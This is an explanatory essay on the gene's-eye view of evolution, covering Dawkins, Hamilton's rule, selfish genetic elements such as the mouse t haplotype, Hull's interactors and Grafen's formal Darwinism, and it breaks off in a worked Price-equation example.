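# The gene's-eye view of evolution and the dispute over whether organisms are vehicles for their genes

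## Genes, fitness and the two questions in the dispute

The gene's-eye view of evolution is the idea that biologists can best explain adaptation by asking which genes outlast their rivals, and why. Richard Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, made it famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that natural selection preserves genes, and that organisms are the vehicles that genes build and travel in. Biologists and philosophers have argued about this for fifty years. Some argue that genes cause nothing in evolution that organisms don't also cause. Others object to the word "selfish", or to the suggestion that a bird or a person is an instrument for copying DNA. Many of these disputes rest on whether we can infer what an animal wants from a correct description of the process that selected it.

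### Selection, and genes "for" things

In a hypothetical population of hares that foxes hunt, some hares run faster than others. Speed is part of a hare's phenotype, its observable traits, including behaviour. Some of the difference in speed comes from a gene, a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their young. The gene has two alleles, alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Hares with one allele, F, have slightly longer legs than hares with the other. Foxes catch fewer of the longer-legged hares, so these hares raise more young, which tend to carry F as well. F becomes more common through natural selection, which doesn't require the hares or foxes to intend the result.

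Fitness means expected reproductive success, which biologists count in offspring or in gene copies. It does not necessarily depend on health or strength, since a hare in superb condition that cannot breed leaves no offspring. Suppose that hares with F raise 2.2 young to adulthood on average and hares without it raise 2.0. If, for simplicity, each hare has one parent and one copy of the gene, the ratio of F to its rival grows by a tenth every generation. Starting from one hare in ten, F reaches half the population in about 23 generations, even though the difference in breeding success is too small for a naturalist to notice in the field.

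Evolution by natural selection requires genetic differences. Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, a reply to the philosopher Mary Midgley, illustrates this with a hunted species. If the fast runners owed their speed entirely to something other than their genes, such as better feeding when young, they would still escape predators in each generation, but they would not pass on their speed, and nothing would evolve. Calling a trait a Darwinian adaptation therefore implies that at least one gene "for" it existed at some time in the past.

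The word "for" in "a gene for brown eyes" has caused a lot of confusion. Dawkins explains that geneticists mean a gene that accounts for a difference in eye colour between individuals who carry it and individuals who carry an alternative, given a normal environment and the other genes common in the population. This is a much weaker claim than that the gene makes brown eyes by itself. Very many genes help build an eye and its pigment, and most genes have several effects that look unconnected. If everyone had brown eyes and two copies of the gene, the phrase "gene for brown eyes" would strictly have no meaning, because there would be no difference for the gene to account for.

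Dawkins's most striking example is a gene for reading, which he used to show that a simple cause can produce a difference between two behaviours even when each is enormously complex. Suppose an allele always causes a brain lesion that results in a specific dyslexia. By the ordinary convention, the normal allele at the same place on the chromosome is then a gene for reading, though nobody supposes that DNA spells out how to read. In a tribe where nearly everyone had the damaging allele, the few carriers of the normal one would be the only people who could learn to read, and literacy would run in families by Mendel's laws, provided that everybody had a chance of schooling. Dawkins knew of no evidence for such a gene. The label is also partly a matter of convenience, since in the Pleistocene the same damaging allele might have been called a gene for being unable to read animal footprints.

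He compares the genome to a recipe. No crumb of a cake corresponds to any single word of the recipe, because the whole recipe produces the whole cake. But if a baker changes one word and bakes a hundred cakes from each version, that word alone explains the consistent difference between the two batches. The comparison supports a claim about differences between cakes, but not the claim that the word made the cake or that it would make the same difference in another oven.

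### Hamilton's rule

A hare's speed helps the hare itself, but much of what animals do helps others. A bird that gives an alarm call helps its neighbours but makes itself easier for a hawk to find. The usual explanation in the mid-twentieth century was that such behaviour serves the group or the species, and that groups of cooperators survive where groups of selfish individuals die out.

The weakness in this explanation is that selection within the group favors birds that don't call. A silent bird benefits from the calls of others without taking the risk itself, so alleles for silence should spread among the callers long before the group as a whole gains or loses anything. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) urged caution about such explanations unless a mathematical model supported them. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had offered one, in which small tribes with many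 altruists grow faster than the rest. Hamilton answered that the number of altruists might rise for a while as their tribe grew, but their share of the tribe would fall from the start, and eventually their number would have to fall too. He thought this could be avoided only if the tribes were periodically reshuffled in a way that brought altruists together again.

W. D. Hamilton was then a doctoral student in London. According to Gardner (2015), in *Hamilton's Rule*, his work was a reaction against the "good of the species" teaching he had met as a Cambridge undergraduate. He had already written a long paper, but a reviewer asked him to split it in two. During the delay he sent a summary to *Nature*, which rejected it at once and suggested a psychological or sociological journal. *The American Naturalist* published the summary as a letter of barely three pages.

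The letter asks the reader to imagine an allele G that inclines its carriers to some altruistic act, and an alternative, g, that does nothing. G will spread, Hamilton argued, if the act benefits G, whatever it does to the animal performing it. Relatives matter because they are likelier than strangers to carry copies of the same allele. If a bird has inherited G from one of its parents, a full sibling has an even chance of having received the same copy from the same parent. For a half-sibling the chance is a quarter, because the parent in question may not be the one they share, and for a first cousin it is an eighth. These fractions are the coefficients of relatedness, written r. In its modern form Hamilton's rule says that selection favours a helping act when

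rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both in expected reproduction. Let an animal die to save three full siblings, and count every life as worth the same number of future offspring. The cost is 1 and the weighted benefit is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so an allele that disposes its carriers to such an act gains. With two siblings the account only balances. Saving eight first cousins also comes out exactly even, at 8 × 1/8 = 1, and it takes a ninth to tip it.

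The r in Hamilton's rule measures genetic similarity relative to the population average, not the overall similarity of two genomes. Gardner notes that this is why people share 99 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees but are related to a brother by only one half. Help given to an average member of the population adds G and g in the proportions in which they already exist, so it does not change their relative frequencies. Helping can also evolve without animals recognising their kin. Where the young settle close to home, neighbours tend to be relatives, and Hamilton thought that warning cries could evolve among them as long as the risk to the caller was very slight.

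The rule can help explain traits that seem unrelated to altruism, such as how long an animal lives after breeding. An animal past breeding has no reproduction of its own left to lose, so its effect on even distant relatives nearby can determine whether selection favours a longer or shorter life. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964) cites a study of moths that fits this reasoning. A predator that finds one camouflaged moth gets better at finding others, and camouflaged moths die soon after breeding. A predator that tastes one brightly coloured, distasteful moth learns to avoid the rest, and these moths live on after breeding.

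Hamilton needed a new quantity to turn a rule about alleles into a statement about whole animals. He named it inclusive fitness in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), the first half of the paper. It is the number of offspring an individual raises, excluding the effects of other animals' help or harm, plus the individual's own effects on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by r. For example, suppose a bird raises two chicks, owes half a chick, on average, to a helper, and enables its sister (r = 0.5) to raise two more than she otherwise would. Its inclusive fitness is 2 − 0.5 + (0.5 × 2) = 2.5. The sister's other chicks do not count because the bird did not help her raise them.

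Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness always rises under selection in his model when animals confer benefits on one another. For harmful acts, he could show only that selection moves a population roughly towards higher average inclusive fitness and may overshoot the peak. The model also assumes slow selection and generations that do not overlap, and he said that it does not cover new mutations. Biologists still argue over how well the rule works for genes whose effects depend on one another. Martin Nowak and his co-authors went further and called kin selection, the process the rule describes, an unnecessary restatement of natural selection, since altruism can also spread among non-relatives if carriers of the allele seek each other out. The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* replies that Hamilton had already identified that mechanism. The reply seems fair on this point, because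 the argument about G requires that help go disproportionately to other carriers, and kinship is just the most common way for that to happen.

### From Hamilton to *The Selfish Gene*

According to *Hamilton's Theory*, a later account of the work, biologists largely ignored the 1964 paper for a decade. The American biologist George C. Williams brought the attack on group benefit to a wider audience in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), in which he asked his colleagues to use the term "adaptation" more sparingly. He argued that biologists should not invoke selection among groups where selection among individuals would explain a trait, and that an effect that happens to help a population survive is no evidence that selection shaped the trait for that purpose. He also proposed that biologists define the gene by how long it persists across generations.

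Dawkins popularized Williams's conception of the gene and Hamilton's arithmetic. In his 1981 reply, he explains that he rejected the "selfish group" as an explanation of altruism. The "selfish individual" was better if its success was measured by inclusive fitness, but people found this hard to calculate and easy to misunderstand. The "selfish gene" gave the same answers more simply. "Selfish" here is a technical term for anything that raises its own survival prospects at another's expense, whether or not it has a motive. An allele that makes a bird risk its life for three siblings is selfish in this sense, even though the bird is altruistic.

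Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, argues that the central message of *The Selfish Gene* was deeply rooted in earlier thought and that Dawkins put it forward for the wrong reason, as a misguided argument against group selection. Historians can easily accept the first claim, given how much of the thinking was in place by 1966. The second depends on how the theory of group selection fared after 1976.

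### Why a gull sits on an egg

There are at least two good answers to the question of why a herring gull broods its eggs. One is that gulls that did so in the past left more descendants. The other is that the sight of the eggs, the gull's hormones and the state of its nervous system cause it to brood now. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave these two kinds of answer their usual names, ultimate and proximate causes. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made it ready to migrate, and a cold air mass that had arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that it would have starved if it had stayed for the winter, and that its ancestors' history had given it a genetic constitution that responds to such cues. "Ultimate" does not mean deeper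 or more real. Mayr insisted that a complete understanding needs both kinds of cause, and thought that biologists had had many needless, heated arguments because one side was talking about mechanism and the other about history.

In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out four questions to ask about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved from earlier forms. Textbooks such as Boise State University's *Tinbergen's Four Questions* sort these under Mayr's two headings, the first two as proximate and the last two as ultimate.

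Dawkins's ultimate explanation for parental care is that alleles that make mothers look after their young are likely to survive in the bodies of the infants, while alleles that make mothers neglect them are likely to end up in dead infants. Care for offspring is one case of Hamilton's rule, with r equal to one half, the same as between full siblings.

The proximate explanation looks quite different, as Tinbergen's observations of herring gulls, which Hamilton draws on, show. For two or three days after hatching, a gull will accept a strange chick placed among its own. By the end of the first week it drives strangers away. Hamilton suggested that the change comes as chicks become able to wander between nests, when a parent that cannot tell them apart will end up caring for unrelated chicks. Two species of tern support this. Noddies, which nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young,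 while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn within four days. Herring gulls are very undiscriminating about eggs, which cannot wander, and will brood a very crude substitute if it has certain features of shape and colour. Hamilton admitted that some evidence fits less well. Emperor penguins that have lost a chick are said to be very eager to foster other birds' young.

Nothing in the gull calculates relatedness. Hamilton worded this carefully, writing that an animal will "seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to their relatedness to it (r), and that it "appears" to be attempting to maximise its inclusive fitness. Mayr distinguished more sharply between an individual's behaviour and natural selection. He held that behaviour can be purposive because the individual carries a program that directs it towards an end, but that natural selection has no purpose and is only the history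 through which such programs came to exist.

Biologists can ask two questions about any product of selection. The first is what selection preserves, which for the gull depends on which chicks lived or died over generations and which alleles they carried. The second is what the gull aims at, if a goal is a state towards which an animal's own mechanisms steer it in varied circumstances. The gull sitting on its dummy egg shows that the two answers can differ, but it does not by itself show what the second answer is. The gull may aim to hatch chicks and have mistaken the dummy for an egg, or it may aim only to sit on things of a certain shape and colour. Its alleles have the same ancestry either way, so an ethologist who wanted to choose between these explanations would have to change what is in the nest and watch what the gull does next.

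## The case for treating genes as the units of selection

A herring gull that cares well for its eggs may raise several chicks, but none is a copy of the gull. Each chick inherits half of its genes from each parent and will pass on half of them to each of its own offspring. The gull dies, but an allele that made it a better parent can last in exact copies for thousands of generations. George Williams and Richard Dawkins built their case on this contrast, arguing that natural selection can build up adaptations only in things that last as copies, and that in sexual species only fairly short stretches of chromosome last in this way. They concluded that adaptations exist for the benefit of genes.

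### Why genes last and organisms don't

An eye or a wing evolves through many small improvements, and later improvements can build on earlier ones only if the earlier ones persist. Suppose the fastest hare in a valley owes its speed to a lucky combination of alleles at fifty places on its chromosomes. When it breeds, it passes only about half of those alleles to each of its young, so the combination disappears. However strongly selection favours that hare, it cannot make the whole combination common and can spread only the alleles that tend to do well in many different combinations.

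Sex breaks up combinations of genes in two ways. Animals carry chromosomes in pairs, and each sperm or egg receives one from each pair at random. A house mouse has 20 pairs, so this alone can produce more than a million different sets (2²⁰). The two members of a pair also line up and swap segments while sperm and eggs are forming, which is called crossing over. The shorter a stretch of DNA is, the less likely it is to be broken up this way. A stretch with one chance in ten of breaking in each generation lasts ten generations on average, and one a thousand times shorter lasts about 10,000.

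The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out that a gene loses half its substance every time it replicates, so the physical object does not last. Dawkins held that the information in the gene's structure endures, and he described the selfish gene as "all replicas of a particular bit of DNA, distributed throughout the world". An obvious objection is that if a gene can outlive its molecules, a gull can outlive its body, since there have been gulls much like it for a very long time.

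Asexual species make the objection harder to answer, because the mother passes on her whole genome almost unchanged. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher treated the entire genome of an asexual organism as a single gene. Dawkins accepted much of this. He wrote that without sex the whole genome would be a replicator, a thing that is copied, and that with sex but no crossing over each chromosome would be one. But he denied that even an asexual organism is a replicator, because it does not pass on changes in its own structure. For example, if a lizard in an all-female species loses a toe, her daughters still hatch with all their toes, whereas they would inherit a change to the DNA in her eggs.

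Some epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, are exceptions to this rule because they pass from parent to offspring. They weaken Dawkins's claim that only the genetic material replicates in biological evolution, but they do not make the lizard a replicator in the way her DNA is, since her young still do not inherit most changes to her body.

Dawkins gave three properties that make a good replicator: longevity (how long a type lasts in the form of copies), fecundity (how many copies it leaves) and copy-fidelity (how accurate the copies are). The effect of fidelity is easy to underestimate because errors accumulate. If one copy in ten contains an error, only about a third of the lineages will still match the original after ten rounds of copying, whereas practically all of them will if the rate is one in a million.

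The immune system complicates the claim that units of selection must be copied with high fidelity. When a microbe invades, the body multiplies the B-cells whose antibodies bind to it, and the antibody genes in these cells mutate at very high rates. The binding improves over successive rounds, so selection can evidently produce adaptation despite a lot of copying error. The improvements die with the animal, since these genes are not in its eggs or sperm. The example suggests that selection requires no single level of fidelity, as long as it works faster than errors accumulate. It can do so here because B-cells that bind well multiply very fast.

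The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith goes further and argues that selection does not require copying. He prefers older criteria, best known from the version the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. They require only that individuals vary, that the variation affects their fitness, and that offspring resemble their parents to some degree. Suppose the birds that breed are 10 grams heavier than the population average, and their young inherit half of that difference. The next generation will be 5 grams heavier on average, though no chick is a copy of either parent. On this account, replicators are a special case in which resemblance is perfect.

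Godfrey-Smith's argument defeats the claim that natural selection is impossible without replicators, but it weakens the case for genes as the units of selection less in animals and plants. Chicks resemble their parents in weight largely because the parents pass on alleles with very few errors, so the imperfect resemblance that his recipe requires usually depends on accurate copying at a lower level.

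### How big a gene is

To apply this argument, biologists had to say how much DNA counts as one gene. Williams gave two definitions in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. In the broader one, a gene is whatever "separates and recombines with appreciable frequency". The narrower one, which philosophers call the evolutionary gene, counts any hereditary information as a gene if selection for or against it is several or many times stronger than its rate of spontaneous change.

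Suppose a stretch of chromosome raises its carriers' fitness by 5 per cent. If mutation and crossing over together alter it once in a thousand generations, selection is fifty times stronger than the rate of change, and the stretch is an evolutionary gene. A much longer stretch with the same benefit might break up once in every five generations. Its rate of change would then be four times the strength of selection, so it would not be an evolutionary gene, though shorter pieces inside it might be. The long stretch could still qualify if its benefit were far greater or if something prevented it from crossing over.

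A gene in this sense therefore has no fixed length or sharp boundaries. Dawkins's definition in *The Selfish Gene* was similar but required a gene to be a portion of chromosome, whereas Williams allowed any hereditary information, whatever it was made of. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent strongly criticised Dawkins's use of the word. Molecular biologists usually use "gene" to mean a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a particular product, but an evolutionary gene may be only part of such a stretch or include several.

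Imprecise gene boundaries do little to weaken the argument, because selection acts on differences. If every hare in the population has identical DNA on either side of the letter that distinguishes F from the alternative allele, we predict the same rate of spread for F whether or not we count that flanking DNA as part of it.

A more serious worry is that Williams's definition makes his conclusion too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a definition, not a discovery". If "gene" means hereditary information that lasts long enough for selection to act on it, then selection acts on genes by definition. Biologists still had to discover how large these lasting units are in real species. They are roughly whole genomes in asexual species but usually small parts of chromosomes in sexual ones, so in sexual species the theory has consequences that a theory about whole animals might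 miss.

Dawkins also had to explain how genes can compete when it takes thousands of them, working together, to build a body. He answered that a gene competes with its alleles. Genes at other places on the chromosomes are part of its environment, much like temperature, food or predators. An allele for sharp teeth may do well in a body whose other genes build a gut suited to meat and badly in a body built to digest grass. Selection can therefore favour alleles that work well together without favouring the group as a unit. In Dawkins's view, genes stay separate when they replicate even though their effects blend as a body develops.

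### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins distinguished between replicators and vehicles to accommodate the fact that predators catch whole organisms, not individual genes, even if genes are what lasts. He introduced the distinction in 1976, partly because he thought that things other than genes, such as ideas, might also replicate. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". *Units and Levels of Selection* (2008) quotes a definition of a vehicle as a relatively discrete entity that houses replicators and can be regarded as a machine programmed to preserve and propagate them.

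Dawkins's definition of a replicator is broad enough to include a sheet of paper that someone photocopies. He narrowed it with two terms. An active replicator affects its own chances of being copied, which excludes a stretch of DNA that has no effect on anything. A germ-line replicator can have an endless line of descendants. Genes in an egg or sperm qualify, but genes in a liver cell do not, because their line ends when the animal dies, even though they replicate when the cell divides. Dawkins was chiefly interested in replicators that are both active and germ-line, because he expected the world to fill with adaptations that preserve them.

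DNA replicates only with the help of elaborate cellular machinery, and no biologist believes that a strand of it on a glass slide might start copying itself. Some critics, including Lewontin, took talk of self-replicating genes to imply this. But the argument from copying concerns only which things are copied, whatever does the copying.

The distinction between replicators and vehicles helped clarify the older dispute over group selection. People who ask whether selection acts on individuals or groups are usually asking about vehicles. They want to know whether the success of alleles depends on how well single animals do or on how well whole groups do. A group such as a beehive can be a vehicle, but neither a bee nor a hive is a replicator, so neither is what adaptations preserve in the long run. Dawkins could therefore agree with his critics that organisms are the immediate targets of natural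 selection and still hold that genes are the units that benefit.

This first version of the theory gave replicators and vehicles equal importance, but Dawkins later gave vehicles a smaller role. He came to think that selection depends on a gene's effects on the world, whether or not they are part of a discrete body, so a spider's web could count as part of the spider's phenotype. By 1994 he was writing that he had coined the term "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it". David Hull had meanwhile proposed "interactor" as a more general word for anything that interacts as a whole with its environment.

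The later position, that a theory of selection can leave organisms out, is much bolder than the earlier one, that organisms are not copied. The argument from copying supports only the earlier position. The hare's allele F spreads because hares with longer legs escape from foxes. Any explanation of why F spread at its rival's expense has to include the legs, and probably the rest of the hare too.

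### Genes that harm their carriers

For the hares, we can follow either the gene or the animal and reach the same prediction. The best evidence for the gene's-eye view comes from cases where the two descriptions seem to diverge, because a gene spreads even though it harms the organisms that carry it.

In ordinary sexual reproduction, each of an animal's two alleles of a gene has an even chance of reaching any given offspring. A gene that reaches more than half of the offspring has an advantage over its rival that does not depend on helping its carrier. Biologists call such genes selfish genetic elements. A well-studied example is the t haplotype in house mice, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17 that geneticists discovered in 1927. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, a male with one copy produces equal numbers of sperm with and without the block, but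 the block acts as both a poison and an antidote. It damages the tails of the sperm that lack it and spares the others. As a result, up to 99 per cent of his offspring may inherit it. Females pass it on to the usual half.

A simplified example shows how such an allele can spread. Suppose that a rare allele gets into 90 per cent of a male carrier's successful sperm and 50 per cent of a female's eggs, and that carriers of both sexes raise only 0.8 times as many young as other mice. While the allele is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. In a stable population an ordinary mouse leaves two surviving young on average, so a carrier leaves 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Half of the carriers are male and half female, which makes the average chance of inheriting the allele (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. In each generation the number of carriers is therefore multiplied by

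2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12

If mice carrying an allele pass it to 70 per cent of their young but raise only 0.8 times as many young as their neighbours, the allele grows by 12 per cent a generation (2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12). It becomes ten times as common in about 20 generations, though every mouse that carries it is worse off. With fair transmission, the number of carriers would fall by a fifth each generation (2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8). At 70 per cent transmission, the allele can spread as long as carriers raise more than about 0.71 times as many young as their neighbours.

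This calculation no longer holds when the allele becomes common, because carriers then mate with each other. Most versions of the t haplotype carry a mutation that kills embryos with two copies. If a male passes the haplotype to 90 per cent of his young and a female to half of hers, 45 per cent of their embryos will inherit two copies and die. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports a loss close to this, with litters about 40 per cent smaller when both parents were carriers (four pups instead of seven).

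The t haplotype also fits Williams's definition unusually well. Crossing over would normally break up a block of its size, 30 to 40 million DNA letters, in roughly one generation in five. But four inversions, segments that are reversed relative to the ordinary chromosome, prevent this and keep the poison and its antidote together. The block contains many genes in the molecular biologist's sense, but it behaves as one evolutionary gene. It is thought to be 1.5 to 2 million years old.

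The mice also give reason for caution, because what happens to whole animals has a large effect on how common the haplotype becomes, despite its advantage in transmission. If the death of embryos with two copies were all that limited it, and males passed it on to 90 per cent of their young, its spread would level off when about two mice in three were carriers. Yet *Genomic resources for wild populations of the house mouse* notes that carriers are rare in natural populations, so other disadvantages must be holding the haplotype back. A male that disables half of his own sperm may father fewer young when a female mates with several males.

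The t haplotype is one of many such cases. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) traces their discovery to 1928, when the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson reported a fruit fly X chromosome that biased its own transmission. Males with such a chromosome father mostly or only daughters, since sons need a Y. Gershenson realised that the chromosome could drive a population extinct by leaving it short of males. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection works for the good of the species.

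Flowering plants show a different kind of conflict, between genes in the mitochondria and genes in the cell nucleus. Most of these plants produce both pollen and seeds, but mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, usually pass only through the seeds. Mitochondria have a few genes of their own, and making pollen usually does nothing to pass these on. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen but lets it make 10 per cent more seeds will at first become 10 per cent more common each generation. The plant loses nearly half of its total reproduction, because it would otherwise have had about as many offspring through pollen as through seeds. Genes in the nucleus pass through both pollen and seeds, and in many species some of them, called "restorers", have evolved to switch pollen production back on.

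Transposable elements are the most abundant selfish elements. These DNA sequences can move to new places in the genome, often by inserting a copy of themselves and leaving the original in place. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s. They make up 30 to 80 per cent of the genome in many animals and plants. Most insertions seem to do little harm, but some disrupt important genes, and researchers have linked such insertions to human diseases including haemophilia and cancer.

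Two papers published back to back in *Nature* in 1980, one by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and the other by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, brought this kind of DNA to the centre of biological debate. Both started from the puzzle that the amount of DNA in a species' cells bears little relation to how complex the species appears to be. Most biologists at the time assumed that the extra DNA must do something useful for the organism, which Doolittle and Sapienza called the "phenotypic paradigm". The two papers offered a simpler explanation for much of it. A sequence that is good at getting itself copied within the genome will accumulate even if it doesn't help the organism.

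This is an impressive result for the gene's-eye view, because biologists who asked what this DNA was for had been looking for benefits that may never have existed. Some transposable elements may still be useful to their hosts. Ågren and Clark note that many adaptive changes in fruit flies and dogs are associated with insertions of these elements. An element can spread without benefiting its host and later become useful to it.

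The argument from copying also implies that selfish elements should be rarer in asexual species. All of an asexual parent's genes go to the same descendants, so a gene that harms its carrier also harms its own chances of being copied and cannot pass into a healthier lineage. Ågren and Clark report that selfish elements generally need sex and outbreeding to spread, and that evidence from transposable elements and from the extra, dispensable chromosomes of some species supports this. However, self-fertilising species tend to have smaller effective populations, which makes selection less efficient at removing harmful DNA and may let more of it build up.

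Biologists once regarded selfish elements as oddities but now find them across the tree of life, as Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) note in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*. But Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, argue on theoretical grounds that the effects of these elements on individuals' bodies and behaviour will often be negligible. Genes elsewhere in the genome share the harm that a selfish element does to the animal but get none of the benefit from its biased transmission, so selection favours genes that suppress it. The more harm the element does, the more a suppressor gains and the faster it spreads. Scott and West also find that selection tends to push selfish elements towards greater effects on the individual, which makes suppression more likely.

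If its proponents are right, the gene's-eye view can explain why biologists so often succeed without it. A naturalist who assumes that a hare's body serves the hare's reproduction will usually be correct, because most of the hare's genes benefit from its reproduction and can suppress the few that don't. But the selfish elements that biologists know about are probably not a fair sample of those that have existed, because one that does no harm may spread quickly to the whole population, leaving no rival to reveal its advantage.

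### A way of thinking or a claim about nature

Dawkins often described genes as though they had aims, and asked "what is a single selfish gene trying to do?" He added that we must always be able to translate such language back into respectable terms. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* calls the gene's-eye view "a way to think about evolution" that describes genes, instead of organisms, as if they were agents. For example, saying that the t haplotype is trying to get into more offspring means that versions of chromosome 17 that disabled rival sperm left more copies than versions that did not.

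The translation doesn't describe what any mouse wants. A male with the t haplotype may look for food, avoid cats and court females exactly as other males do, while the haplotype acts on his sperm. The haplotype also doesn't have a goal in the sense that a gull might have one.

Defenders of the gene's-eye view have offered both advice on how to think about evolution and empirical claims about it. "Ask which alleles a trait helps" is advice, which biologists can judge by whether it leads to discoveries, even if other ways of thinking are equally accurate. "Much of this genome spread without benefiting its carriers" is an empirical claim that evidence could overturn. Success with one kind of statement does not automatically support the other. The 1980 papers show that the advice was fruitful, but not that every case of selection is ultimately selection among genes.

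The evolutionary biologist Arvid Ågren defends the gene's-eye view mainly as a way of thinking. In *Selfish genetic elements and the gene's-eye view of evolution* (2016), he credits it with helping biologists make sense of new observations and form new hypotheses. He acknowledges that other frameworks can also describe selfish genetic elements, and concludes that biologists should keep several models because different models bring out different aspects of how these elements evolve.

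The mouse calculation shows why this is a reasonable position. Multilevel selection, a rival framework, treats evolution as the combined result of selection at more than one level, so the figure of 1.12 can be split into two parts. Within carriers, the allele gains on its alternative by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Between mice, carriers do only 0.8 times as well as non-carriers. The product is again 1.12. The gene's-eye view makes it obvious that the allele will spread, while the multilevel description highlights that it spreads despite harming the mice that carry it. No count of mice or alleles could decide between the two descriptions, and some critics conclude that gene frequencies are only a record of selection that happens elsewhere.

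In the abstract of a lecture for the book's fiftieth anniversary, University of Bergen's *Darwin Day 2026* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that many of Dawkins's insights "are importantly correct and stand the test of time", despite the criticisms and fifty years of scientific advances. This is a stronger endorsement than calling the view useful, though he says "many", so some insights may not have lasted. Okasha treats it as a further question whether the doctrine of the selfish gene has any implications for understanding human behaviour.

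## The case for treating organisms as agents with interests of their own

Most biologists who accept that genes outlast organisms still explain behaviour by asking what the organism gains from it. Ågren (2023), in *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis*, gives a rough measure of this from a 2018 congress of evolutionary biologists in Montpellier, which drew about 2,700 people. Only six of its 78 symposia attracted fewer submissions than the one on genetic conflicts.

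*Immortal Cooperation* (2019), a blog post on *The Selfish Gene*, quotes Dawkins's own advice to treat the body, "as an approximation", as an agent "trying" to do something. He recommended this for convenience, since he thought bringing genes into every discussion of behaviour would be as tedious as bringing quanta into a discussion of how a car works.

Defenders of the organism argue that treating it as an agent is more than a convenience, because organisms play the causal role in selection and adaptations belong to them. Some also argue from the mathematics of selection that it is the organism that has a goal.

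### Interactors

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins's replicators do two jobs. Genes get copied, and their effects on bodies and behaviour influence how many of those copies survive. Hull kept "replicator" for whatever passes on its structure in copying, and introduced "interactor" for whatever does the second job. *Units and Levels of Selection*, by the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, gives his definition of an interactor as something that interacts directly with its environment, as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others.

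When a fox chases a hare, the whole hare escapes or dies, and its alleles become more or less common as a result. Hull included this order of events in his definition of selection, as a process in which interactors survive and multiply unequally and so cause the replicators that produced them to survive unequally.

Hull avoided the word "vehicle" for two reasons. First, it suggests passivity, since a car goes where its driver decides. Hull's interactors are active causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Second, it assumes that genes build a body and ride inside it, which isn't true of all selection. When a transposable element spreads by copying itself around the genome, the properties that matter belong to the DNA, so the same molecule is both replicator and interactor.

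Dawkins did not see the need for Hull's new word, "interactor", as he says in a passage of *The Genetic Book of the Dead* (2024) that Znews published in Vietnamese translation. But "interactor" leaves open whether an organism acts on behalf of its genes, while "vehicle" implies that it does. Calling the hare an interactor means only that the whole hare takes part in selection.

### Who owns an adaptation

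Lloyd separates four questions that biologists often treat as one when they argue about units of selection: what interacts with the environment, what gets copied, what benefits in the long run, and what has the adaptations. Dawkins answered the last two with replicators, because only replicators persist. Lloyd objects that this decides by definition what has the adaptations. Alleles may well be what survives in the long run, but it takes a further argument to show that the hare's legs are the allele's adaptation rather than the hare's.

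The dispute arises partly because biologists use "adaptation" in two senses. It can mean any trait that selection produced, or only a trait that is well designed for its owner. George Williams insisted on the stricter sense when he discussed fruit flies that C. H. Waddington had selected for a deformity called bithorax, in which part of the body develops as a second thorax. Selection had produced the trait, but Williams called it a disruption of development and refused to count it as an adaptation.

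The stricter sense favours the organism. The hare does the running, and its legs are good for that. The allele F may differ from its rival by a single letter of DNA, and neither version is better engineered. If adaptation means good design, as Williams thought, the design is in the hare's muscles, bones and reflexes and in how they work together. Dawkins could reply that the legs are there only because they preserved copies of F. That would be a good explanation of how hares came to have them, but the legs could still belong to the hare and serve it while it lives.

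The fact that organisms interact with the environment as wholes doesn't show that they have adaptations of their own. A herd of deer may outrun wolves together, but its speed may result only from individual deer having evolved to save themselves. Biologists therefore distinguish a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd. An organism is also a collection, of cells and genes, so its defenders need a reason to treat it differently from the herd.

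### Organisms as maximizers

The mathematical reason for treating organisms as agents connects two ways of describing selection. Population geneticists follow allele frequencies, while field biologists more often treat an animal as if it were choosing among options and ask which would leave it the most descendants. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen tried to prove that the geneticists' description justifies the field biologists', in what he called the formal Darwinism project.

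Imagine four birds, each with one copy of a gene and, for simplicity, only one parent. Two carry allele G and raise three young each. The other two carry g and raise two each. G therefore rises from half of the population to six birds in ten. The Price equation, named after the American population geneticist George Price, gives the same result:

Δp = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here p is 1 for a bird with G and 0 for a bird without it, w is the number of young a bird raises, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, p), measures how much having G goes together with raising more young. In this population Cov(w, p) is 0.25 and w̄ is 2.5, so the change is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1.

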